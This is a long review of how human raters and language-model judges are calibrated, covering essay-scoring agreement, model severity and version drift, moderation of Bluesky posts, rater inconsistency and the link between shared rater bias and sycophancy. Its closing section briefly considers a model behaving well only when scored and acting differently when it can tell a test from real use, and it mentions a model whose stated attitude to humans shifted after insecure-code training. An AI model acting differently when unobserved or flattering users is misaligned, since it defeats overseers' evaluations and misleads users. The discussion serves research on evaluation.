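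Human raters agree with each other on this collection at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.745, and testing programmes usually require at least 0.70 from an automated scorer. None of the 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached 0.70. The best, GLM-5.2, reached 0.604, and the median was 0.481. Size explained little of the difference, since Gemma 4 reached 0.578 with one twenty-fourth as many parameters as GLM-5.2.

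Rangel and Davalos also gave the first 50 essays to four models from Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, while GLM-5.2 reached 0.594 on the same essays. If those figures hold, the strongest models need only a rubric to agree with raters about as well as raters agree with each other. But the 95 per cent interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.588 to 0.853, so 50 essays are too few to tell whether it matches human raters or does no better than GLM-5.2.

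Simpler measures make the weaker models look better than they are. The open-weight models came within one point of the human score on 82 to 95 per cent of essays, but a rater who gave every essay a 3 would have done so on 85 per cent, with a kappa of zero.

### Cut-points and essay length

The open-weight models gave too many middling scores, and 97 per cent of their scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 per cent of human scores. They gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to those that people had scored 1. If the models rank essays well and their only error is in how they spread scores across the scale, a few human-scored essays should be enough to correct their scores.

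Rangel and Davalos tested this with between 25 and 400 human-scored essays. They used these to pick the three best models and to fit the formula

s = β₀ + β₁m + β₂ℓ,

where m is the average of the three models' scores and ℓ is the natural logarithm of the number of words. They then fitted five cut-points that turn s into a score from 1 to 6. In one run with 100 essays, the formula was s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39ℓ. An essay of 610 words that received a 3 from all three models had an s of about 3.7. That is above the third cut-point, 3.43, and below the fourth, 4.08, so the essay got a 4. The human score was 5.

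The table shows the average kappa on essays that the researchers had not used for fitting.

| Method | 25 scored essays | 100 scored essays | 400 scored essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no correction | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best single model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Three models with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Essay length alone with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
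| Three models and length with cut-points | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

Twenty-five scored essays were therefore enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.70, and 100 were enough to match human raters. With this mix of scores, 25 scores contain at most about 53 bits, not much more than the 39 bits in the feedback that Attali's trainees received. Models that other researchers fine-tuned on this collection, which has more than 17,000 scored essays in its public training set, reached 0.78 to 0.80, so most of the available agreement came from the first few dozen labels.

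Rangel and Davalos's results only partly support their conclusion that poor calibration, not a lack of ability, limits zero-shot scoring. Cut-points can correct the scale but cannot reverse the order of two essays. With 100 scored essays, averaging three models and adding cut-points raised kappa by only 0.046. Adding length, which does change the order, raised it by a further 0.137. In the formula above, doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to s, while an extra point from all three models adds only 0.57.

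The models' rankings also matched the human ranking only moderately well. The median correlation between a model's scores and the human scores was 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a model and the human raters would agree on which of two essays is better about 68 per cent of the time. A finer scale might have shown a closer match, because whole-number scores hide any difference a model could detect between two essays that both receive a 3.

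### Whether length is part of quality

Scores based on essay length alone agreed with the human raters' scores better than any open-weight model's scores did. Length had a correlation of 0.73 with the human scores, compared with a median of 0.42 with the models' scores. The models scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth about 0.8 points lower.

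Raters may have good reason to give longer essays higher scores. A pupil who has more to argue usually writes more, and a very short essay has little room for evidence, so length may be a rough measure of something the rubric rewards and the models miss. Or raters who work quickly may be impressed by length itself. Rangel and Davalos think models that give length less weight may follow the rubric more closely. They advise against using length to make important decisions about pupils.

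The results for new essay topics are mixed. When the researchers fitted the formula on six topics and tested it on a seventh, kappa averaged 0.74, so the link between length and score is not limited to one assignment. But on the topic of car-free cities, which had the longest essays, the formula reached only 0.63, while the best model without correction reached 0.70. Across topics, the correlation between length and human scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. A standard of quality should not depend so much on the assignment, although some assignments may reward development more than others.

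Like the models' scores, the scores of Attali's new raters depended less on length than experienced raters' scores did. With experience, raters may learn to notice how fully a writer develops an idea, or they may learn to use length as a shortcut. Researchers could test these explanations by adding words to an essay without adding ideas and having raters score both versions.

The system clearly learned from the calibration to predict what raters do, but it did not have to learn anything about good writing to do so. A pupil who knew the formula could raise a score by padding. The models' scores did capture something besides length, because their median correlation with the human scores was still 0.36 when length was held constant.

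### Severity in 12 model judges

Models do not all make the same errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined 12 models with the methods testing programmes use to study human raters. The main set was 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. Every model scored every essay three times with the official rubric and no examples.

On average, Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points higher than the human score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a gap of 219 points. An ENEM essay score is the sum of five scores that each move in steps of 40, so the strictest and most lenient models differed by an average of more than one step per score. All 12 models had nearly the same correlation with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a model by its correlation could not have told how strict it was.

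Human raters also differ in severity, but those in testing programmes usually differ much less than the models do. Sunkavalli compared 11 of the models with pairs of trained raters on four sets of English essays. The two raters' average scores differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15 to 33 per cent. Part of this contrast comes from comparing the range across 11 models with the difference between only two people, but the models' standard deviations were still 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

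However, the people had been trained to agree with each other, while the models had received only a rubric. People who are less closely calibrated can differ almost as much as the models did. The eight supervisors who rated apprentice teachers spanned a range of 2.37 logits and the 12 models spanned 2.72, although logits from different scales are not strictly comparable.

A model's severity can change with the rubric's wording. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the models in nearly the same order from strict to lenient, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably. A correction for severity may therefore apply only to the rubric wording and type of essay used to measure it.

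### Anchor essays with and without explanations

A constant difference in severity should be easy to remove. To test how many human-scored essays (anchors) this takes, Sunkavalli corrected each model's scores by its average difference from the human scores. The typical error (the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight) fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Ten anchors therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that 100 gave. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them reduced the error to 154 points with 100 anchors.

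Most of the models' error remained after correction. By Sunkavalli's figures, the human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, which is also the typical error from giving every essay the average score. The typical error was above this level for the uncorrected models and only slightly below it for the corrected ones.

The correction matters most when a score determines a decision, such as pass or fail. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap models failed essays that had passed on the human score, and these made up 56 per cent of all essays. With 100 anchors this fell to 10 per cent, but another 16 per cent of essays now passed despite failing on the human score. Averaging repeated scores from one model would not have helped much, because each model already scored the same essay consistently.

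*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a more extreme version of this split. Giving the models scored examples brought their marks for physics essays much closer to the human scale, but their ranking of the essays had almost no relation to the human ranking, with or without the examples. Human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, so there was little shared standard for the examples to convey.

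Explained examples seem to help more. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score stories by pupils in grades 6 to 8 from 0 to 4. They tried ordinary prompts and structured ones, which explained what the score was meant to measure, what counted as evidence and how to get from evidence to a score. The structured prompt with examples contained five anchor responses, one at each score, each with the evidence and reasoning behind its score.

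| Prompt | Kappa with human scores | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no examples | 0.63–0.64 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Ordinary, with examples | 0.69–0.71 | 0.75–0.76 |
| Structured, no examples | 0.68–0.73 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Structured, with five explained anchors | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.89 |

Structure and examples each raised kappa by about 0.07 when used alone. Together they raised it by about 0.21. Rank correlation also rose, so the model ranked the stories more as the human raters did, which a simple correction for severity cannot achieve. This is the closest machine equivalent of a NAEP training session, and it suggests that models, like people, can learn a lot from a few anchors when someone explains them. The finding also fits the Auto-Rubric result, in which preference pairs helped only after a model had turned them into written criteria.

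The model still fell short of the human raters, who agreed with each other at 0.94 to 0.96. Their agreement was much higher than on the essays Rangel and Davalos used, where the same model reached a kappa of 0.317. The rubric, the task and the raters' training therefore affect these figures as much as the choice of model does.

### Model updates and human drift

Human raters drift from day to day, whereas a model with unchanged parameters and settings should keep the same standard. But the company that runs the model can replace it with a newer version. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions on the same ENEM essays and found a significant change in severity in every comparison.

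| Older version | Newer version | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes had no consistent direction, even within one family of models. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, its scores would have fallen by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, with no change in the pupils' writing.

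In Measurement Incorporated's study, several years of drift among human raters changed students' results by less than one point on scales at least 432 points long. Those results combined many questions, which would dilute a change in essay scoring, but a change of 13 per cent of the scale is still much larger. Drift partly cancels out across human raters, but when one model scores every essay, any change in its scoring affects every student in full.

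The change is also much easier to detect and correct than human drift. A model can rescore old essays without remembering them, at almost no cost. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have revealed four of the five changes at least 86 per cent of the time, though detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Fitting a new correction with 100 anchors almost entirely removed the 133-point fall. Models therefore need upkeep, as human raters do, but only when the version changes, not every day.

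Midway through the study, one company withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like Sunkavalli's. A testing programme that loses a human rater can train another to the same standard, and it would have to do the same to replace a withdrawn model.

### Moderating posts from a written policy

In content moderation, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether models learn more from a platform's written policy or from its past decisions, using ModerationBench, their set of 4,000 labelled Bluesky posts. In one version of the test, a model read up to 3,014 words of policy. In the other, it saw ten past examples of each of nine kinds of violation and ten safe posts, about 100 posts in all.

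The table gives results for random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Past decisions | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
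| Gemma 4 | Past decisions | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | Internal rules | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini 3.5 performed about as well with about 100 example decisions as with a written policy of about 3,000 words. The difference of 0.01 between the two is too small to be meaningful, because only 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules and a single post changes recall by almost four points. Most of the other open-weight models did better with the written policy. The policy was also faster to use, since Gemma 4 took about six and a half times as long when it had to process the examples with every new post.

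The model did best when shown typical examples of each violation. It did badly when shown the past violations most similar to the new post, because it then flagged too many posts, often as rude.

Detailed rules helped by making models flag fewer posts. With only the names and short descriptions of the labels, models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding details of what counts as a violation or an exception roughly halved the number of flagged posts and improved F1 by up to 25 per cent. The models could already roughly identify offensive posts, much as new moderators can, and the details specified which of those posts Bluesky allows.

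The researchers who set the standard may not have done much better than an F1 of 0.60 themselves before they resolved their disagreements. Two of them first labelled 100 posts, discussed where they disagreed and wrote rules for difficult cases. They then disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts. If all 31 disagreements were about whether a post was safe, and both had flagged at most the 27 posts that were finally labelled unsafe, their F1 with each other was at most 54/(54 + 31), or 0.64. It would be higher if some disagreements were only about which label to use. The two settled 21 of the 31 through further discussion, and a third researcher decided the rest.

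### Agreement about rudeness

Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, compared models and people on a narrower question. They collected 520 Bluesky posts that the platform had labelled rude and 786 random posts with no label. Two of the researchers judged each post by Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness, and seven models received the same definition.

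Given a 12-word definition, the models agreed with Bluesky's labels on 84 to 91 per cent of posts. This is within the range for the three human sources (the two researchers and Bluesky's moderators), who agreed with each other on 83 to 92 per cent. A definition that short is enough only for a reader who already knows what "crude" and "disrespectful" mean in practice, so the result is good evidence that models now start with much of the ordinary idea of rudeness.

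Two features of the study make the agreement look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Most of the posts were probably easy, because the sample combined random posts with ones that Bluesky had already labelled. The researchers also counted a post as rude if the company hosting the model refused to process it. Microsoft's filters blocked more than 130 of the roughly 1,300 posts, so some of the correct answers came from those filters rather than the model.

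The mix of posts also explains why models look so much better here than on ModerationBench. When all three human sources agreed that a post was not rude, the models agreed 91 to 96 per cent of the time. But if a model caught every violation and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of acceptable posts, then among 1,000 posts with 27 violations it would raise 27 correct flags and about 49 false ones, a precision of only 0.36.

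For intolerance and threats, most of the models made the opposite mistake. They almost never flagged posts that everyone considered acceptable, but missed substantially more of the posts that everyone considered violations. A shared general idea of a threat apparently does not determine how serious a remark must be before a moderator should act.

### Where large sets of labels still help

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that OpenAI trained from its general open-weight models specifically to read a policy and apply it. In one test, the model had to apply several policies to a text at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger safeguard model was correct on 46.3 per cent of texts, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general model it started from and 43.2 per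 cent for GPT-5 with reasoning.

The test is stricter than those figures suggest. If there were ten policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right about each policy 92.6 per cent of the time would get all ten right on only 46 per cent of texts. The improvement over the general model also shows that reading policies is partly a skill that training can improve. Developers do that training once, and it then reduces the supervision that each new policy needs.

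OpenAI nevertheless found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can do better than a model that reasons directly from the policy, and it recommends considering such a classifier for more complex risks. It gives no figures for the difference, and the finding dates from October 2025, before the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested. But it is reason to doubt that good written guidance can always replace a large set of labels. The labels may settle borderline cases that no one has written down, or they may reflect habits of the labellers, as essay length might.

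A model can also learn one standard so thoroughly that it applies another poorly. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 4, a safety model, on a fixed list of harms. On the random posts in ModerationBench, it reached an F1 of 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model behind it, reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. The extra supervision made the model worse at this task because it was based on a different standard.

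### Scoring ability before preference training

Most of the models in these comparisons had already learned from human feedback, so their zero-shot results do not show how much scoring ability comes from text alone. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied 25 small base models (0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters), which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or satisfy preferences. They received the grading instructions and 75 responses from BESTEP, an English test for Taiwanese college students.

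The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the point where it would write the score. They fitted a simple formula to predict the human score from this activity, each time leaving out one response and testing the formula on it. For the longest task, an essay, the formula explained 77 per cent of the variation in human scores on average, at the layer where it worked best. This implies a correlation of at least 0.88. There were only 30 essays, so the researchers fitted each formula to 29 human scores.

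The models' own scores were much worse. Across all 75 responses, their median correlation with the human scores was 0.41, and only seven of the 25 models reached 0.6. Text prediction had apparently given them most of the information needed to tell good essays from bad ones, but not the ability to express it as a score. This fits the earlier finding that later training mostly makes existing abilities easier to use.

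The figure of 77 per cent probably overstates how well the models represented quality. Huang and colleagues chose the best of 16 to 42 layers after seeing the results. Their check against shuffled scores rules out chance as an explanation, but not essay length, and a formula that only tracked length could have predicted human scores fairly well. For short answers, which averaged 47 words, the formula explained only 43 per cent of the variation.

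The models also represented essay quality in a rather general way. When Huang and colleagues shifted a model's internal activity in the direction associated with better grammar, the model gave a higher score to an essay with poor grammar. Shifting it in the direction of a different criterion, such as vocabulary, raised the score almost as much. On average, the difference between using the matching criterion and a different one was less than 0.01 points. The models may have learned this pattern from human raters, whose scores for separate criteria also tend to move together, or they may have failed to separate the criteria.

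The study does not show how much preference training adds, because it has no instruction-trained versions for comparison. Running the same test on one model before and after preference training, with essay length held constant, would give a better answer.

### Where the comparison is unfair

Most of these studies gave the models less training in the task than the human raters. The BESTEP raters used the same public rubrics that Huang and colleagues gave the models, but the raters also attended workshops with real responses. The zero-shot models in Sunkavalli's study and in Rangel and Davalos's study had only a rubric. Sunkavalli also limited each answer to 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the score, and tested older versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus than Rangel and Davalos did.

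The human scores also define the right answer. If a rater overlooks a weak argument in a long essay and a model detects it, the model's correct score counts as an error. A model can still agree with a rater more closely than another rater does, because it makes fewer random mistakes. This may be how the fine-tuned models reached agreement of 0.78 to 0.80 on essays where raters agreed with each other at 0.745.

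Other features of the comparison favour the models. Rangel and Davalos got 0.758 by averaging the three best of 18 models and fitting the result to the human scores, whereas 0.745 is the agreement between one rater and another. If kappa is treated as a correlation, the average of three such raters would agree with a fourth at about 0.82. Some of the essays have also been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training text. Sunkavalli looked for signs that models could recite the essays and found none, but a model might have learned from them without being able to repeat them.

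Neither essay study included people given only the rubric, who would be the fairest comparison for a zero-shot model. Another way to make the comparison fairer is to train both the people and the model. In *I code or AI code* (2026), people and an AI system prepared to rate teaching with the same manual. The people took a two-day course and then scored two sets of five samples, with individual feedback and group discussion after each set. The AI system received 16 lesson transcripts with the human raters' scores and notes, half as worked examples and half as practice.

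## Conceptual arguments: what agreement after training does and does not mean

Two raters who give an essay the same score may both believe it deserves that score, or may both be following a scoring guide they disagree with. No measure of agreement can distinguish the two cases. If training mainly produces compliance, its short length shows that people pick up rules quickly, but is weak evidence of how far they share values.

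### Imposed and recorded standards

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling instructions. Prescriptive instructions tell raters to apply one standard and set their own opinions aside, so disagreement means that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear. Descriptive instructions ask for raters' opinions, as a survey does, and disagreement may be what the researcher wants to record.

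Suppose a post reads "Traffic wardens are scum, every last one of them." If a researcher asks for personal opinions, one rater may call it hateful because it shows contempt for a whole group, while another sees a motorist venting frustration. Röttger and colleagues used a short definition that counts a post as hate speech only if it is abusive and targets a protected group, such as women. Traffic wardens are an occupational group, not a protected one, so under that definition both raters should answer "not hate speech", even though the first still finds the post hateful.

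Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts under a different set of instructions. Earlier raters had split two to one on every post, so the posts were hard cases.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
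| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters. It is low in the first two rows because one label was much more common than the other, so random labels in the same proportions would have matched about two thirds of the time.

Because the assignment was random, the people with detailed guidelines probably held opinions as divided as everyone else's. They still applied a common standard, which is good evidence that agreement after instruction does not require shared values. But Röttger and colleagues did not ask this group for their personal opinions afterwards, so the guidelines may also have changed some of their opinions.

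If training changed what raters thought good writing was, the change should survive a break. GRE essay raters became less accurate after longer gaps between sessions, so they may have been remembering a rule more than holding a belief. This evidence is indirect and weak, because a rater can forget the line between a 3 and a 4 without changing her mind about good writing.

### Three roles for raters

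Whether compliance is a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they judge cases the designers have no time for, and answer as the designers would. In the evidence role, they provide information about something independent of the designers, such as a fact or a community's opinions. In the authority role, a representative group decides how the system should behave, and its decision counts because of whom the group represents, even if the designers disagree.

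The table gives four of Coyne's examples. The last column applies the argument to rater calibration.

| Question for raters | Role Coyne recommends | Effect of training raters on the designers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | Teaches them the tone the designers want |
| Is this advice about a medicine's dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Helps only if the designers' answers are right |
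| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | Replaces the community's views with the designers' |
| Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | Takes away the group's independence |

Calibration suits the extension role. For example, OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors by comparing their judgements with its own, and Coyne quotes the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". Essay scoring also fits, because an expert panel decides what counts as a 4 and may overrule any rater who disagrees.

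When ratings are used as evidence, agreement after training needs more careful interpretation, because calibration can make a panel less accurate even as it makes each rater more accurate. Suppose 11 raters judge independently whether statements are true, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority vote is right 92 per cent of the time. A trainer who is right 80 per cent of the time then teaches them all to answer exactly as she would. Agreement between any two raters rises from 58 to 100 per cent and each rater's accuracy rises to 80 per cent, but the panel's accuracy falls to 80 per cent. This risk is smaller when raters train on cases with known answers, such as the safe dose of a common medicine.

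Coyne argues that when raters serve as an authority, designers destroy the independence that gives the group its authority if they select raters who agree with them, calibrate raters with worked examples, or overrule them. This may go too far, since judges instruct juries on the law without deciding the verdict, and Coyne accepts that a group's idea of harmfulness has to be a reasonable one. It seems that designers can explain what the question means without undermining the group's authority, but can't give raters an answer key for the disputed cases.

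The roles can also overlap. If designers want raters to follow the community's judgement rather than the designers' own, they should choose people who know the community well. But instructions often leave the role unclear. OpenAI told its contractors to check that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, public opinion or her own view, and suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters often agree so little. If so, developers need some of their labels just to average out confusion that one more sentence of instructions could have prevented.

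### Whether labels measure preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels reflect no stable preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot, and the wording of the question then affects their answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a scale that went up to 100. In PRISM, 20 per cent of pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 per cent were. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request with the same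 meaning.

The researchers also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and attributed 57 per cent of those 44 to the absence of any preference. They classified the ratings by the content of the exchange, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as a missing preference because people have little reason to prefer one greeting to another. Some of the inconsistency may also come from how raters use the scale. Someone who always finds a greeting acceptable may not remember whether "acceptable" meant 50 or 100, and a few anchor examples could settle that.

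Choosing between fixed options avoids the problem of scale, but people are still inconsistent. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 200 texts twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between chatbot responses. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions.

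| What people judged again | Time between judgements | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which earlier raters had disagreed | Two weeks | 74% |
| Chatbot responses, after a strong first preference | Three days | 74% |
| Chatbot responses, after a slight first preference | Three days | 59% |
| Kidney patients, controversial cases | Up to two weeks | About 80% |
| Kidney patients, uncontroversial cases | Up to two weeks | 98–99% |

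(Boerstler and colleagues report how often people made their own more common choice, which was 86 to 88 per cent of the time in the controversial cases. The table converts this into the chance that two answers match.)

Abercrombie and colleagues found that people contradicted themselves on 26 per cent of texts and one another on 33 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement between people therefore also occurs within one person. The problem was not specific to values, since people were just as inconsistent about whether one sentence followed from another. Researchers seldom check for this inconsistency. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported a measure of it among more than 80,000 on language technology.

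People may have a preference even if they answer inconsistently. In the chatbot study, people made the same choice 68 per cent of the time overall, as would happen if they chose their favourite 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a steady leaning is a weak preference. The kidney study also supports this. People changed their answers more often when the factors they cared about gave little reason to favour either patient. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste is an unlikely explanation.

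Some changes of mind may be improvements. When they had to give reasons in interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count. Averaging first answers with reconsidered ones treats both as equally good.

### Random errors and shared errors

The usual reply to these doubts is that errors cancel out over many labels. Reidsma and Carletta tested this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), using simulated data with known true labels. When the simulated raters made random mistakes, a neural network did not reproduce most of them, and its predictions matched the true labels better than they matched the raters' labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) similarly reports that a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised scored close to one trained on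 the original labels.

The reply fails when raters make the same mistake. Reidsma and Carletta also simulated raters who used one label too often, and the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels contained the same error, so the network could look more accurate than it was. When the underlying pattern was weak, this happened even when raters agreed at a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers took to guarantee good data.

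Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data of their own, but collecting more labels would not correct a shared bias, whatever its cause. Suppose two kinds of response are equally good and tired raters choose the more soothing one 55 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the margin of error from about three percentage points to about 0.3, but the estimate stays near 55 per cent when it should be 50.

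Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, may be an example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters favour agreement, a reward model can learn to reward it. Training then increases sycophancy if sycophantic responses are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly. But preference data do not always favour sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, with many ties, and that the largest differences often occurred where the user deserved agreement.

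Ghafouri and colleagues found that how consistently people rate may be related to how much harm they see. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. This may not mean that the consistent raters were right, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

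Calibration moves raters toward a common answer, which reduces random error but can add shared error. If an answer key rewards long essays too much, good training will teach every rater the same mistake, and agreement will rise.

### From essay scores to human values

Essay raters learn a narrow standard that experts have settled, and they apply it to essays much like the ones they have already seen. Human values cover far more, nobody has the job of settling them, and people have to apply them in situations unlike any they have seen.

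The inference from raters to machines still works fairly well when someone has already stated the standard. Like an essay rubric, a platform's content policy and OpenAI's Model Spec each have an owner who can say what counts as correct. The learner also has the same task in each case, which is to use what it already knows and learn where the standard differs. Detailed guidelines brought people with divided opinions to 94 per cent agreement, and 70 preference pairs were enough to produce a rubric that improved a capable judge model. For this task, a well-prepared learner may need no additional supervision beyond a few dozen examples and some careful writing.

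New cases still cause disagreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to improve its guidelines before five people labelled each item, and they still disagreed on borderline cases. All five gave different labels only about 1 per cent of the time, which the paper treats as a sign of clear guidelines. That is weak evidence, because with five possible labels, random answers would all differ only about 4 per cent of the time. Applying a standard always involves a little choice, because any guidelines have gaps that raters fill with their own judgement, as Röttger and colleagues also accept.

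The inference fails for choosing the standard itself. Experts agree on the answers before calibration starts, so the count of 20 essays leaves out the work of reaching that agreement. As with frame-of-reference training, raters' agreement after training does not show that the standard is good.

On a contested question, there may be no single answer to teach, and a developer may first need to know how people are split. If 60 per cent of a random sample of 20 people favour one option, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. Reducing it to three points takes about 1,000 people. A more efficient learner still cannot find out from 20 people what the other 980 think, although earlier surveys might help it guess. Even a perfect estimate would not determine what an AI system should do when people are split 60 to 40.

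Models can learn such divisions from few opinions on each case. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judge models to predict what share of people would prefer each response, not just which one the majority would choose. With 50,000 labels, they got better results by labelling 50,000 pairs once each than 5,000 pairs ten times each, though the training methods also differed. The labels came from a Gemini model playing randomly chosen characters, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method captures real public opinion.

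People can agree about a moral case without agreeing on how to weigh one good thing against another. This limits the support that a defender of the wider inference could draw from people's agreement about much of morality. In one of the uncontroversial kidney cases, for example, the favoured patient would gain 15 more years of life, had more dependants and had waited longer, so people could agree on that choice if they merely thought each of these things was good. The controversial cases forced them to weigh years of life against other factors, and they disagreed. An AI system will face both kinds of case, and it will not learn how to weigh such factors from the uncontroversial ones.

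### Recognising a value and adopting it

Learning to recognise what people value is different from learning to care about it. A rater can score essays accurately without caring whether anyone writes well, and a successful fraudster knows what honest people approve of. Rater training doesn't try to make raters care, because employers pay them to apply the standard either way. If value learning requires a system to act on a standard even when nobody is checking, the evidence from raters covers only part of the task.

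The best reply is that a judge model does not need to care about the values it recognises, because developers can use its judgements to train a second model, as they did with InstructGPT. Most of that training needs no human labels. On this view, the right comparison between people and machines is how much supervision each needs to learn to recognise a value.

The reply depends on the second model behaving the same way when no judge is scoring it. A model might produce approved responses only because training rewards them, and act differently where it expects no reward. Its scored responses would look the same either way, so labelling more of them would not reveal the difference. Testing programmes face a milder version of this problem, because raters might work carefully only when someone is checking, so they hide check answers among ordinary ones. Hidden tests can help with AI systems too,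 but less if the system can tell a test from real use.

None of this shows that adopting a value takes more examples than recognising one. A person may take up a cause after a single experience, and the model that learned to write insecure code changed its stated attitude to humans without any training on that subject. The number of labels needed for accurate judgement is a poor guide to what it takes to change how a person or a model acts, which may be more or less.
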